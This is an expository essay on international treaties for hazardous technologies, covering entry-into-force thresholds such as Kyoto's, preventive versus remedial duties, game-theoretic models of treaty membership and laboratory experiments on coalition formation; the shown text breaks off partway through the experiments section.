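# Treaties on frontier technologies: duties to prevent harm, duties to repair it, and how many parties a treaty needs

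## How a treaty takes effect, and the two kinds of duty it can impose

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. States have used treaties to limit or manage technologies whose accidents and misuse can cause harm across borders, including nuclear reactors, chemical weapons, ozone-destroying gases, hazardous waste and, since 2024, artificial intelligence. The Arms Trade Treaty, which covers the trade in conventional weapons, took effect less than two years after its adoption in 2013. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took just over seven years, and several treaties from the 1990s on compensation for cross-border damage have never taken effect.

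Part of the difference may come from the duty itself, since preventing harm and paying for it place different burdens on a state at different times. It may also matter how many states must join before the treaty binds any of them, and whether the states that export a risky good or those that receive it pay for enforcement. Game theory can show which incentives would lead a self-interested state to join, if the model's assumptions hold, and laboratory experiments can show whether people playing for small sums respond to those incentives. Statistical studies find patterns across many treaties but cannot easily separate a treaty's effect from the characteristics of the states that chose to join it. Histories of single treaties show what governments did and in what order, but they cover too few cases to isolate a cause. The AI agreements are too recent to show much beyond what governments will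 sign.

### From an agreed text to a binding treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) is a treaty that sets out the rules for making treaties. Negotiators finished it in May 1969, but it did not take effect until January 1980 because it needed more ratifications.

The first step in making a treaty is adoption, when the negotiators settle the wording. All the states that drew up the text must agree to adopt it, unless they met at an international conference, where two-thirds of those present and voting are enough. Adoption does not bind any state to the treaty's substance. Only procedural clauses apply from that day, such as those on how states may join and how many must do so, because they are needed to determine when enough states have ratified.

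Signature usually comes next. States can agree that signature alone will bind them, but treaties on dangerous technologies nearly always require ratification as well, the formal act by which a state tells the others that it accepts the treaty as binding. A government may first need a vote in parliament, but internationally a state normally ratifies by handing a document to the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records (often the UN Secretary-General). A state that never signed can become bound by accession instead, which is common. The United Nations lists 83 signatories and 192 parties for the Kyoto Protocol, so more than a hundred parties joined without signing.

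A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it has one limited duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, it must refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. It does not have to start carrying out the treaty, so a government that has signed a treaty on chemical exports may go on approving exports as before. But a government that has signed a promise to return looted artefacts may not auction them before ratifying, because the sale would make the promise impossible to keep.

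The duty also ends easily, with no notice period or penalty, once the signatory makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States did this with the Arms Trade Treaty, whose *Treaty Status* page now lists it as a signatory that "no longer intends to become a party". Leaving after ratification is harder. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may not be free to leave at all, and if it is, it must give at least twelve months' notice.

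Under Article 18, states that have already ratified a treaty must also refrain from defeating it while they wait for others to ratify, but only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The Convention sets no number of years, so after two or three decades it is doubtful whether even the states that ratified early still owe each other anything under this article.

A treaty starts to bind its parties when it enters into force. From then on, they must perform it in good faith and may not use their own domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. The treaty does not normally apply to earlier events. A state that joins later usually takes on the duties from the date it joins. A state that stays out has none of these duties unless it consents to them or the same rule binds it as customary law, the unwritten law that develops from the consistent practice of states.

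### What a participation threshold counts

Drafters may set any condition for a treaty's entry into force. If they set none, every state that negotiated the text must consent before the treaty binds any of them. Large treaties almost always replace that default with a participation threshold, which is a required number or kind of ratifications.

The simplest threshold for a treaty to take effect is a number of ratifications, as in the Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect ninety days after its fiftieth. A weighted count also requires the ratifying states to account for a set share of the problem. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A treaty can also require ratification by named states, which gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification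 by 44 particular countries. Drafters can combine these conditions, as in the Council of Europe's AI convention, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members.

Kyoto's dates show how much the weighting can matter. The United Nations record has Iceland as the fifty-fifth party, on 23 May 2002. The only other industrialised countries that had ratified by then were the Czech Republic and Romania. In the table of 1990 emissions that the UNFCCC (1997), the UN climate convention, published for this purpose, those three together come to about 2.5% of the industrialised total. With a plain count of 55 the Protocol would have been on its way into force at that point, with almost none of the relevant emissions inside it. (The European Union's members ratified eight days later, so the gap would have been short. Nobody could have relied on that in 1997.)

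The same table shows who could block the treaty. These are the totals if every industrialised country ratified except the ones in the left-hand column:

| Countries that stay out | Share of 1990 emissions left | Enough for 55%? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | yes |
| United States, Japan | 55.3% | yes, barely |
| United States, Russia | 46.5% | no |
| United States, Australia | 61.8% | yes |
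| United States, Australia, Germany | 54.4% | no |
| United States, Australia, Japan | 53.2% | no |

At first, no single country could have blocked Kyoto, not even the United States with 36.1% of the emissions. After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, Russia, with 17.4%, could block it alone. Australia also held back, until December 2007, which gave Germany and Japan the same power. Both had ratified by early June 2002, and from then on the outcome depended on Russia rather than on the count of 55 parties. Russia's ratification in November 2004, which UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* described as vital, brought the Protocol into force the following February for 128 parties.

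### In force, but with enough members?

A treaty can be in force and still lack the members it needs. Its critical mass is the set of parties at which it achieves its aim, or at which joining becomes worthwhile for the rest. That set depends on the problem the treaty addresses, and the treaty need not mention it. The participation threshold is at best the drafters' guess at the critical mass, and often it is a compromise between those who wanted the treaty to take effect quickly and those who did not want to be bound before their rivals.

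The Arms Trade Treaty passed its threshold of fifty parties in September 2014, according to a notice in the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2014) file, and by 2026 it had 118. China is a party, but the United States and Russia, two of the largest arms exporters, are not, and neither is India, one of the largest buyers. The treaty's entry into force does not show whether it can regulate the arms trade without those three, which depends on markets and diplomacy. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar problem that is easier to measure, since more than a third of the emissions counted for its threshold came from a country outside it.

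Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not lapse merely because withdrawals reduce its membership below the number needed for it to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and later withdrew, and the Protocol stayed in force without it.

### One shipment, before and after the leak

The duties a treaty imposes matter as much as the number of parties to it. A hypothetical case shows the main division among these duties. A company in an upstream country sells 200 tonnes of a toxic solvent to a factory in the country downstream, and a barge will carry it along the river that connects them.

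Before the barge leaves, the upstream government requires a licence, reviews a risk assessment before granting it, and inspects the tanks. It also tells the downstream government what the barge is carrying. If the two countries have agreed on prior informed consent, the barge stays at the dock until the downstream government says yes. These are all preventive obligations, which are duties to act before harm occurs. A ban on the solvent or a cap on the quantity would also be a preventive obligation.

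Then a valve fails, still on the upstream side, and 40 tonnes drift over the border. The fishery loses its season and a town shuts its water intake for three weeks. Somebody must now clean the river, compensate the fishermen and the town, and take back the remaining cargo. These are remedial obligations, which arise only after the harm has happened. The emergency call to the downstream authorities is a borderline case between prevention and remedy. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly created to codify and develop international law, counted such warnings as prevention, even where the risk appears only after the activity has begun.

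A duty to prevent harm costs money on every voyage, even when no valve fails, and other governments can check fairly easily whether a country has a licensing office. A duty to repair it costs almost nothing until an accident, and then perhaps a great deal, in an amount nobody knew when the treaty was signed. The distinction is not sharp, because a company that expects to pay for leaks has a reason to replace its valves. A remedial treaty can also require work in advance, since a country may have to pass new liability and insurance laws before the first barge sails.

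The fullest general statement of the duty to prevent harm is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). They apply to lawful activities whose physical consequences risk causing significant harm to another state, and do not cover harm from monetary or social policy. The risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster, and "significant" means more than detectable but less than serious. The state where the activity takes place must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm or at least to minimise the risk. It must not let the activity begin without its authorisation, which must follow an assessment of the possible damage abroad.

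The standard is due diligence, so a government is judged by its conduct, and the leak alone does not prove a breach. Under the Commission's commentary, the care required depends on the degree of hazard, and governments are expected to keep up with changes in technology. Poorer countries may do less, but every government must keep some watch over hazardous work on its territory. A state does not bear the risk of consequences that no properly informed observer could have foreseen, but it must keep looking for activities that have become dangerous. The downstream country in the example has a right to take part in managing the risk, but not to stop the activity. Prior informed consent goes further, since it lets the importing state refuse the shipment.

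The Commission explained that it put prevention first because compensation often cannot restore what an accident destroyed. It expects the operator to pay for prevention in its own operation and the state to pay for regulators and monitoring.

### Who answers for the damage

After the leak, the fishermen's prospects depend on which of three legal routes is open.

If the upstream government had no licensing rules for solvents, or its inspector signed the papers without looking at the tanks, the state has broken its duty of prevention, and the law of state responsibility applies. The state must compensate for any damage it cannot undo, including lost profits that the claimant can establish. An annex to the International Law Commission's 2024 report treats that rule as customary law, which applies without a special treaty. A similar case occurred in 1986, when chemicals from the Swiss company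 Sandoz poisoned the Rhine. The Commission recounts that the Swiss government acknowledged it had lacked due diligence in regulating its industry.

How much compensation a responsible state owes is less settled. The rule states a general principle without detailed criteria, and the Commission has returned to it. Oyarzabal (2026) noted in a July statement that the words "financially assessable" in the rule were meant to exclude moral damage to a state, such as an affront to its rights that causes no loss to people or property.

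Suppose instead that the upstream government met all its duties, but a sound, certified valve failed anyway. The fishermen then have no claim under state responsibility, which requires a breach. A treaty can still require the state to pay because the harm came from its territory or its activity. Governments have rarely accepted this kind of liability, known as state liability without breach. The best-known case where they have is damage on the ground from falling space objects.

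The more common solution is a civil liability treaty, which avoids using state funds as far as possible. It lets the fishermen sue a private operator, here the barge owner or the chemical company, in a national court under rules that all the parties to the treaty share. Such treaties often use channelling, which places all liability on one named actor, so that victims do not have to work out whether the valve-maker, the shipper or the crew was at fault.

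Accidents happen even where a state has met its duties of prevention, so the International Law Commission's *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) aim to provide prompt and adequate compensation for victims. Under the principles, states should make the operator liable without proof of fault, require it to carry insurance or other financial security, and ensure that more money is available if that runs out. The Commission used "should" for these measures and "shall" for other duties, such as warning affected states of an accident and giving national courts the power to hear claims.

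Neither the prevention articles nor the compensation principles have become a treaty. The International Law Commission worked on both under a mandate that dates from 1978, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* by Pemmaraju (2023), who guided the work from 1997 to 2006. The Commission drafted the prevention articles in the form of a treaty, with a preamble that opens "The States Parties", and the compensation text as a set of principles for the General Assembly to endorse. The UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) took note of the principles and commended them to governments, which does not make them binding. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) page lists no treaty based on the prevention articles. The general duty to keep activities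 at home from damaging other states still binds states, since the International Court of Justice treated it in 1996 as part of international law. For compensation, the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) urge states to write separate treaties for particular categories of hazardous activity.

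## What theory predicts about who joins

No court or police force can make a state join a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that a treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Barrett compared the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. When one state pays to protect the ozone layer, every other state gets the same protection, including those that pay nothing, which economists call free riders.

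### Why only four of ten states join

Suppose N equal states face a common danger, and each can supply one unit of prevention, for example by closing a hazardous plant. Each unit gives every state, including the supplier, a benefit b and costs the supplier c. Because b is smaller than c, a state that acts alone loses. But c is smaller than Nb, so every state gains if they all act.

Suppose k of these states sign a treaty and decide together what is best for the group. Each member's unit costs the group c and brings it a benefit of kb. The members therefore act only if kb is at least c, so k must be at least c/b.

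The stable treaty size is the smallest whole number at or above c/b. At that size, if one member leaves, the rest fall below c/b and stop contributing, so the leaver loses the net gain it had as a member. (If c/b is a whole number, that gain is zero and the member is indifferent.) An outsider stays out because it would pay c to join and get back only b from its own unit. In any larger group, enough members remain after one departure to keep contributing, so a member that leaves saves c and loses only b.

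With ten states, b = 1 and c = 3.5, the ratio c/b is 3.5 and the stable treaty has four members:

| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider nets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 6 | 39 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 8 | 52 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

A member deciding whether to leave compares its payoff with what an outsider would get if the treaty had one member fewer. At five members, it gets 1.5 by staying and 4 by leaving, so it leaves. At four, it gets 0.5 by staying and 0 by leaving, so it stays. With four members, the ten states receive a total payoff of 26 out of a possible 65. The model doesn't predict which of the 210 possible groups of four will join, and every state would rather be one of the six outsiders.

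The four stay together because the other three would stop if one left. Those three would lose 0.5 each by going on. The nine left in a treaty of ten could also threaten to stop, but nobody should believe them, because they would net 5.5 each by going on and nothing by stopping. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, describes the mechanism as a carrot and a stick. The coalition does more when a country joins and less when one leaves, and doing less also hurts the remaining members.

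The number four comes from the chosen costs, but most versions of the model produce small coalitions. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of this work. The early models gave two or three members, and a common version with quadratic benefits and costs never gives more than four, however many countries there are. Making the states unequal can produce large treaties, but mainly by adding members that contribute little to prevention. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, reported that stable coalitions improve only marginally on having no treaty. He noted that models in which states meet repeatedly reach similar conclusions if they allow only punishments that the punishers would not later bargain away.

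The simple model predicts full membership where states have the least to gain from it. When c is 9.5, all ten states join, but full cooperation is worth only 5 to them in total. When c is 1.5, full cooperation would be worth 85, but only two states join and the ten gain 17 in total. A long list of parties is therefore weak evidence that a treaty achieves much.

The result also depends on how far ahead governments look. In the basic model, a state that leaves a treaty of eight expects the other seven to stay. A more far-sighted government would see that a treaty of seven is also unstable, and that others would leave until four remained. Its net benefit would then be 4 as an outsider, compared with 4.5 as a member of the treaty of eight, so it stays. Far-sighted states can therefore sustain a treaty of either four or eight members. They still cannot sustain a treaty of ten, because a state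 that leaves expects the departures to stop at eight, which would give it a net benefit of 8 as an outsider instead of 6.5 as a member.

States can also join a treaty and then break their promises. Barrett (1998) argued that enforcing compliance is a lesser problem for cooperation than deterring free riders. In the example, a member of a treaty of five or more that quietly withholds its unit saves 3.5 and loses 1, the same gain of 2.5 that it would get by leaving openly. So whatever deters open exit should also deter a quiet breach, provided that the others can detect it.

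Kyoto fits this only partly. Canada ratified it, but in 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target, according to Barrett (2008) in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. Barrett argues that a climate treaty must succeed on participation, compliance and the size of the required cuts together, since a gain on one often comes at the expense of another. Nearly every state joined the 1992 climate convention and all of them complied with it, but it did not require any of them to cut emissions.

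### A threshold of ten, and what follows one refusal

Suppose the drafters add a clause under which the treaty takes effect only when all ten states have ratified. Each state's refusal is then decisive. If the other nine have ratified, the tenth gets 6.5 by joining them and nothing by refusing, because its refusal leaves no treaty to ride on. Ratifying early carries no risk either, since a treaty that is not in force costs its parties nothing. All ten may therefore join. (They may also all stay away, if each expects somebody else to refuse and sees no point in going first.)

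States choose such thresholds themselves, and *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) includes that choice in its model. The states first settle on a threshold and then decide whether to sign. In the model, a binding threshold sustains a treaty that some of the states join, and all states may agree to the threshold even when some do not intend to sign. A state that plans to stay out can still gain from the threshold. In the ten-state example, it nets 4 from the basic treaty of four, but 9 if a threshold of nine keeps all the others in. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) tested a similar voting stage with paid participants in a laboratory.

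The threshold's weak point is that the other states may not let the treaty die after a refusal. Suppose nine states have ratified and the tenth announces that it never will. Under the text, the treaty fails and all ten get nothing. But the nine can write a new treaty with a threshold of nine and net 5.5 each, and the refuser then nets 9 instead of the 6.5 it would have netted by joining. A government that foresees this will refuse. The same reasoning applies to the ninth state under the new treaty, then to the eighth, and so on, with each refuser gaining 2.5. The refusals stop at four members, because three states would not go on without a fourth. The only threshold that survives renegotiation is therefore four, the number of states that would have joined with no threshold at all.

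Renegotiation is seldom certain, though, and a threshold can work if governments merely doubt that it will happen. If the nine would give up with probability p and otherwise go ahead, a refuser expects 9(1 − p), which falls below 6.5 once p exceeds about 28%. For a treaty that needs five members, p must exceed 62.5%, because each refuser has less to lose. So requiring everyone to ratify can work with less doubt than a middling threshold needs, at least where a single refusal is the only danger.

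Some theorists get full participation by assuming that one departure destroys the whole agreement. Grabisch and colleagues trace this approach to Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens, and it amounts to treating a threshold of ten as perfectly credible. The usual model makes the opposite extreme assumption, that the remaining members always carry on in their own interest. Which assumption is right depends on what governments would do after a refusal, and that can't be determined mathematically.

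Law helps only partly. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* considers agreements in which countries promise to cut emissions in proportion to each other's cuts. If countries are free to go back on those promises, the promises are "cheap talk" and the original problem returns. The paper responds that treaties in force are legally binding. But a threshold for entry into force is meant to influence states before the treaty is in force, when nothing stops those that have ratified from agreeing on a new text.

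Kyoto's negotiators came close to such a test in 2001, when the United States announced that it would not ratify. In Barrett's 2008 account, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon "sinks" (such as forests) as a condition of ratifying, and the remaining countries went ahead on easier terms. The episode shows governments preferring a weaker treaty to none, but not what happens when a refusal makes the threshold impossible to meet, because Kyoto's threshold of 55% of emissions was still within reach without the United States.

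### Making it costly to stay outside

A treaty can also penalize states that stay out, usually by restricting trade with them. Suppose that each outsider loses 0.6 in trade for every member, so that a treaty of five members imposes a loss of 3. Suppose also that members must supply their unit however few they are. If m other states are already in, a state nets m + 1 − 3.5 by joining and m − 0.6m by staying out. Joining is better when 0.6m exceeds 2.5, which requires at least five other states to be in.

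| Other states already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 3.6 |

The model has two equilibria, one where no state joins the treaty and one where every state does. In either case, no state can do better by changing its own choice alone. The critical mass is five states. Membership tends to fall back towards zero below that number and to grow towards everybody above it, which is why this is called a tipping model.

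In a coordination game, each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that linking trade to a shared good produces a coordination game at best. This improves on the prisoner's dilemma because full participation can sustain itself. But the model does not predict which equilibrium the states will reach, and Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, warned that laboratory evidence contradicts the assumption that identical players coordinate without trouble.

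A participation threshold can help with that. If the treaty takes effect only at six ratifications, no state bears the losses of joining early. A threshold of six is also far more credible than the threshold of ten. Even if five states went ahead without the sixth, the sixth would net 2 by refusing and 2.5 by joining, so it would gain nothing by refusing. Once more than six have joined, the trade losses from leaving keep them in, and the threshold is no longer needed.

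The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that members act however few they are. If they act only when there are at least four of them, as in the basic model, the treaty can get stuck at four, because a fifth state would net 1.5 by joining and 1.6 by staying out. If the trade loss is 0.7 per member instead of 0.6, the payoff from staying out drops to 1.2 and the fifth state joins.

Trade restrictions also hurt members, because they lose a customer or a supplier. If each member loses 0.2 for every state left outside, a sixth member nets 1.7 instead of 2.5, which is less than the 2 it would get by staying out, so the critical mass rises from five other states to six. Once every state has joined, no trade is lost, so the restriction hurts members least when it works purely as a threat.

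But members must be willing to carry out the threat. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. In 2008 Barrett used this case as an example of a threat that worked and contrasted it with Kyoto's penalties. A country that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. But it could bargain for a looser cap in that period or miss the target again.

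He also warned that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, which limits how far drafters can change the figure of 0.6. A threatened restriction is more credible if members would want to impose it anyway. Barrett argued that the Montreal Protocol's ban on trading ozone-depleting substances with non-members was credible because it also kept production from moving to those countries.

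### Paying for members, and charging those who leave

States that want more prevention can also pay for it without joining the treaty. *International environmental agreements with support* (Ansink, Weikard and Withagen, 2019) adds these "supporters" to the standard model, where they pay treaty members so that more states will join. Grabisch and colleagues describe supporters in their review of earlier work but do not include them in their own model.

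In *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and MPR*, states first decide whether to become supporters. The supporters then accept or reject a payment plan from an international agency, the other states decide whether to join the treaty, and finally every state chooses how much to cut. In an earlier version, Ansink and Withagen (2016) found that support enlarges the stable treaty and leaves everyone better off, including the supporters and the free riders.

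How well support works in the ten-state example depends on c, the cost of prevention. Each member of a treaty larger than four needs a payment of at least 2.5 to stay, since that is what it would gain by leaving. If five supporters pay five members, each supporter gives 2.5 and ends up with 2.5. Support fails because each supporter could have had 4 as an outsider to the unsupported treaty of four. With c at 1.5, a member needs only 0.5 to stay, so two supporters can hold eight members by paying 2 each. The supporters then net 6 and the members 7, while without support only two states would join and no state would net more than 2.

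Barrett argued in 1999 that side payments have virtually no effect on what a treaty can sustain when states carry out their threats and promises only if they want to. Payments may only replace one problem with another, because rich countries that would not cut emissions must now be relied on to pay. In the supporter model, the supporters commit to pay before the others decide whether to join. The two views differ mainly on whether that commitment is believable.

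Grabisch and colleagues add a charge for leaving a treaty. In their example, pollution harms three of four countries. Countries join or leave one at a time, and are more likely to make a move the more they gain from it. If leaving is free, the process always ends with a treaty between two of the three harmed countries, and total emissions fall by about 8%. If the charge is at least 1.424, no country ever leaves and all four can end up in the treaty, which cuts emissions by about 28%.

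The fourth country would gain 1.424 by leaving the full treaty, since it earns 4.5 outside and 3.076 inside. A charge of that size is nearly a third of its outside income. The paper suggests that the charge could be damage to a country's reputation. That damage would have to be large, and international law adds little to it, since a state that is free to withdraw must give notice but faces no penalty.

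Full membership is also unlikely in this example, because it requires the country that pollution does not harm to move first, which has a 19% probability. Otherwise the treaty still stops at two members. According to the paper, far-sighted countries would choose the path to full membership because none of them loses by it. But the unharmed country starts the treaty only because of an accounting convention that counts every country's income as zero until one has joined.

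In another model, members have a reason to stay in a treaty even without a charge for leaving. FEEM's *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2014) summarises work by Battaglini and Harstad in which countries also invest in green technology. Once a country has invested, negotiators can ask more of it in the next round, and countries that expect this invest too little. A long agreement removes the problem, but in the model only large coalitions commit to long agreements. If a member leaves, the others may therefore lose their long agreement, and the member that left would lose its benefits too. Large treaties can form under these conditions, but if states can write investment into the treaty from the start, most of them free ride.

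### When the harm runs one way

The ten-state model describes prevention that benefits everyone equally. Compensation needs a different example, with two states. A company in one state causes an average harm of 2 a year in the other, which it could prevent by taking care, at a cost of 1. Without a treaty, it has no reason to do so, because the victims are abroad and cannot make it pay.

Under a civil liability treaty, the company must pay for the harm, so it spends 1 on care to avoid a bill of 2. If each state has such a company, each state bears a cost of 1, avoids a harm of 2, and so gains 1 by joining. States also have less reason to free ride than in the ten-state model, because the treaty can limit compensation to victims in states that have joined.

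If the harm runs only one way, the exporting state spends 1 and gets nothing back, while the importing state gains 2. The exporter therefore stays out, even though the two states together would be better off by 1.

A preventive treaty that requires the same care directly gives the same result. The exporter still spends 1, the importer still gains 2, and the exporter still stays out unless joining brings it some other benefit. So the model alone does not show that preventive treaties attract more parties than remedial ones. In the model, the direction of the harm determines who gains from joining. The four-country example supports this, because a country that pollution does not harm never gains by joining a treaty that others have already formed.

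Joining could give a state market access. Suppose the exporter earns 1.5 from selling the risky product, and the importer gains 1.2 from using it, before counting the harm. The importer announces that it will buy only from states that have joined the treaty. The exporter would lose 1.5 by staying out, so it spends 1 on care, joins, and keeps 0.5. The threat is credible because, without care, the harm to the importer is 2, which exceeds its benefit of 1.2, so it would rather not buy. If the benefit were 3, the importer would keep buying even without care, and the exporter could ignore the threat.

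The importer can attach this condition to either kind of treaty. It can turn away goods that lack a safety licence or carriers that lack insurance for the damage they might cause. It could instead pay the exporter between 1 and 2 to join, if the exporter trusted it to keep paying.

The equality between the two duties holds only on average. If the harm of 2 a year is a one-in-ten chance each year of a harm of 20, a preventive duty costs the exporter 1 every year. A remedial duty costs a company that takes no care nothing in nine years out of ten and 20 in the other. A cautious finance ministry might prefer the small certain cost, and a government facing an election might prefer to risk the large one. These preferences could favour either kind of treaty, and the model does not predict which is more common.

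### When liability fails to make a company careful

In the two-state example, liability worked because the company expected to pay for all the harm it caused, but often a company would not expect to. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984), an economic analysis of accident law within a single country, set out four considerations for choosing between making injurers pay afterwards and regulating them beforehand.

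The effect of liability depends partly on whether the injurer can pay. Suppose a company faces the one-in-ten chance of a harm of 20 but has assets of only 5. It can never pay more than 5, so its expected bill is 0.5 a year, and it will not spend 1 on care. Care would save it money only if its assets were more than 10. Shavell (1986) modelled such companies in detail in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

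Another difficulty is that victims may not sue successfully. If they win compensation in only four cases out of ten, even a rich company expects to pay 0.8 a year, so it again skips the care. A regulator who requires the care in advance avoids both difficulties, as long as the company obeys.

The choice also depends on who knows more about the risk. A company often understands its own plant better than any official does, which favours letting the company decide and making it pay for mistakes. For some hazards, a public authority can learn more than a single firm would, which favours regulation. Liability is usually cheaper to administer, because courts become involved only after an accident, while a regulator must inspect careful and careless companies alike.

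Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) shows that using liability and regulation together is generally best. Regulators err because they know too little about the risk, and liability falls short because injurers escape suit or cannot pay.

Two of these difficulties get worse when harm crosses a border, because victims must sue in a foreign court or collect from a company whose assets are abroad. Civil liability treaties usually respond by making insurance compulsory and channelling liability to a single party.

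Shavell asked what would be best for a society that counts everyone's costs, but a government deciding whether to ratify counts mainly its own. For the exporting state whose company has assets of 5, a liability treaty without compulsory insurance costs 0.5 a year, half the cost of taking care, so it is the easier treaty to join. But it prevents no harm, because the company goes on as before. If the importer insists on insurance for the full 20, the company will take care, but the treaty will then cost the exporter 1 a year, which gives it a stronger reason to stay out.

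## Laboratory experiments on joining and penalties

The models do not determine what the rest of a group does when one member refuses to join. A participation threshold of ten members works only if the other nine might give up on the treaty after a refusal, and a trade penalty works only if enough players expect the others to join. Economists have tested thresholds and penalties with volunteers who play for points that the experimenters convert into money.

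Most of these experiments start from the same game. Each player receives some points and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot benefits every player, including those who put in nothing, and the payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

### When one player holds out

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) let players bind themselves to contribute. Groups of four played 20 rounds with the same partners. In each round every player had 20 points and could volunteer to commit all of them. The players then learned how many had volunteered, and the volunteers voted on whether to go ahead. A single no vote stopped the agreement. If it passed, the volunteers' points went into the pot automatically and they shared a cost of 2 points, while the others contributed whatever they liked.

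Each point in the pot gave every player 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in another. Forty-four people played each version, and 76 more played the same games without the option to commit.

When each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every player, three volunteers who formed an agreement without the fourth player earned 23.3 points each, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The fourth player earned 44. If all four joined, each earned 31.5. A player who cared only about points would accept the agreement of three, but groups with three volunteers went ahead only 23% of the time, compared with 69% for groups with four. When the return was 0.65, the rates were 37% and 91%.

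In the earlier ten-state example, a threshold of ten could hold if each state saw more than a 28% chance that the rest would give up. Here the three volunteers gave up 77% of the time at the lower return and 63% at the higher one, so joining was better than holding out. At the lower return, if nobody contributes after a failed vote, a player facing three volunteers could expect about 25.5 points from holding out and 28 from joining.

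By voting down smaller agreements, the players in effect set a threshold of four. This hurt them when the return was 0.4 and helped them when it was 0.65. At 0.4, the groups got 51% of the possible gain from cooperation, but would have got about 71% if three players had always committed. At 0.65, an agreement needed only two players to make its members better off. The groups got 70% of the possible gain, compared with about 48% if only two players had always committed.

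The option to commit raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points at the lower return. At the higher return, contributions rose from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members could not cheat in these versions. In another version they could, but the penalty took away whatever they had withheld, and the results were much the same after a slower start.

Four is a small number of parties for a treaty. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, repeated the game with 308 students in groups of four, eight and twelve, again for 20 rounds. Each player had 10 points, and each member of an agreement paid 1 point towards it. The experimenters lowered the return per point as the group grew, so that an agreement covering a given share of the players, such as three-quarters, was worth the same to its members at every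 group size.

| Group size | Rounds with an agreement | Attempts in which everyone volunteered | Success rate when at least 75% but not all volunteered | Average contribution (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 37% | 44% | 6.0 |
| 8 | 15% | 12% | 11% | 3.2 |
| 12 | 11% | 2% | 13% | 2.4 |

About a fifth of the players always voted against an agreement that covered most but not all of the group, though they nearly always voted yes when everyone had volunteered. Their share did not change significantly with group size, but one vote against was enough to block an agreement, and a larger group is more likely to include at least one such player. Among the groups that voted on such an agreement, 42% of the groups of four included one of these players, compared with 90% of the groups of twelve.

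Part of this comes from the voting rule, and few treaties have a similar one. The closest is the rule in the nuclear test ban treaty, under which any of the states named in the treaty can keep it from entering into force by not ratifying it.

### Easier terms, or a say in the terms

Drafters who want more members often ask less of each one. Finus and others had shown in theory that modest treaties can attract enough extra members to do more good overall than demanding ones. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) tested this in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* with 500 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten for ten rounds.

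A player's payoff was ten times the group's total contribution, minus the square of the player's own contribution. A player acting alone did best by giving 5 points, which left everyone with 475 if all ten did it. The group did best if everyone gave 50, which paid 2,500 each. A hundred students played under each of five rules:

| Rule | Average number of members | Average contribution | Average payoff |
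|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | 12.3 | 905 |
| Members must give what is best for the members together | 3.5 | 12.1 | 959 |
| Members must give half of that | 3.2 | 8.5 | 727 |
| Members each propose a minimum, and the lowest binds them | 5.1 | 14.8 | 1,060 |
| All ten must take part, and the lowest proposal binds them | 10 | 22.1 | 1,419 |

In theory, halving what the agreement demanded of its members should have brought in six. It brought in about three, the same as the stricter rule, and the players ended up worse off than with no agreement.

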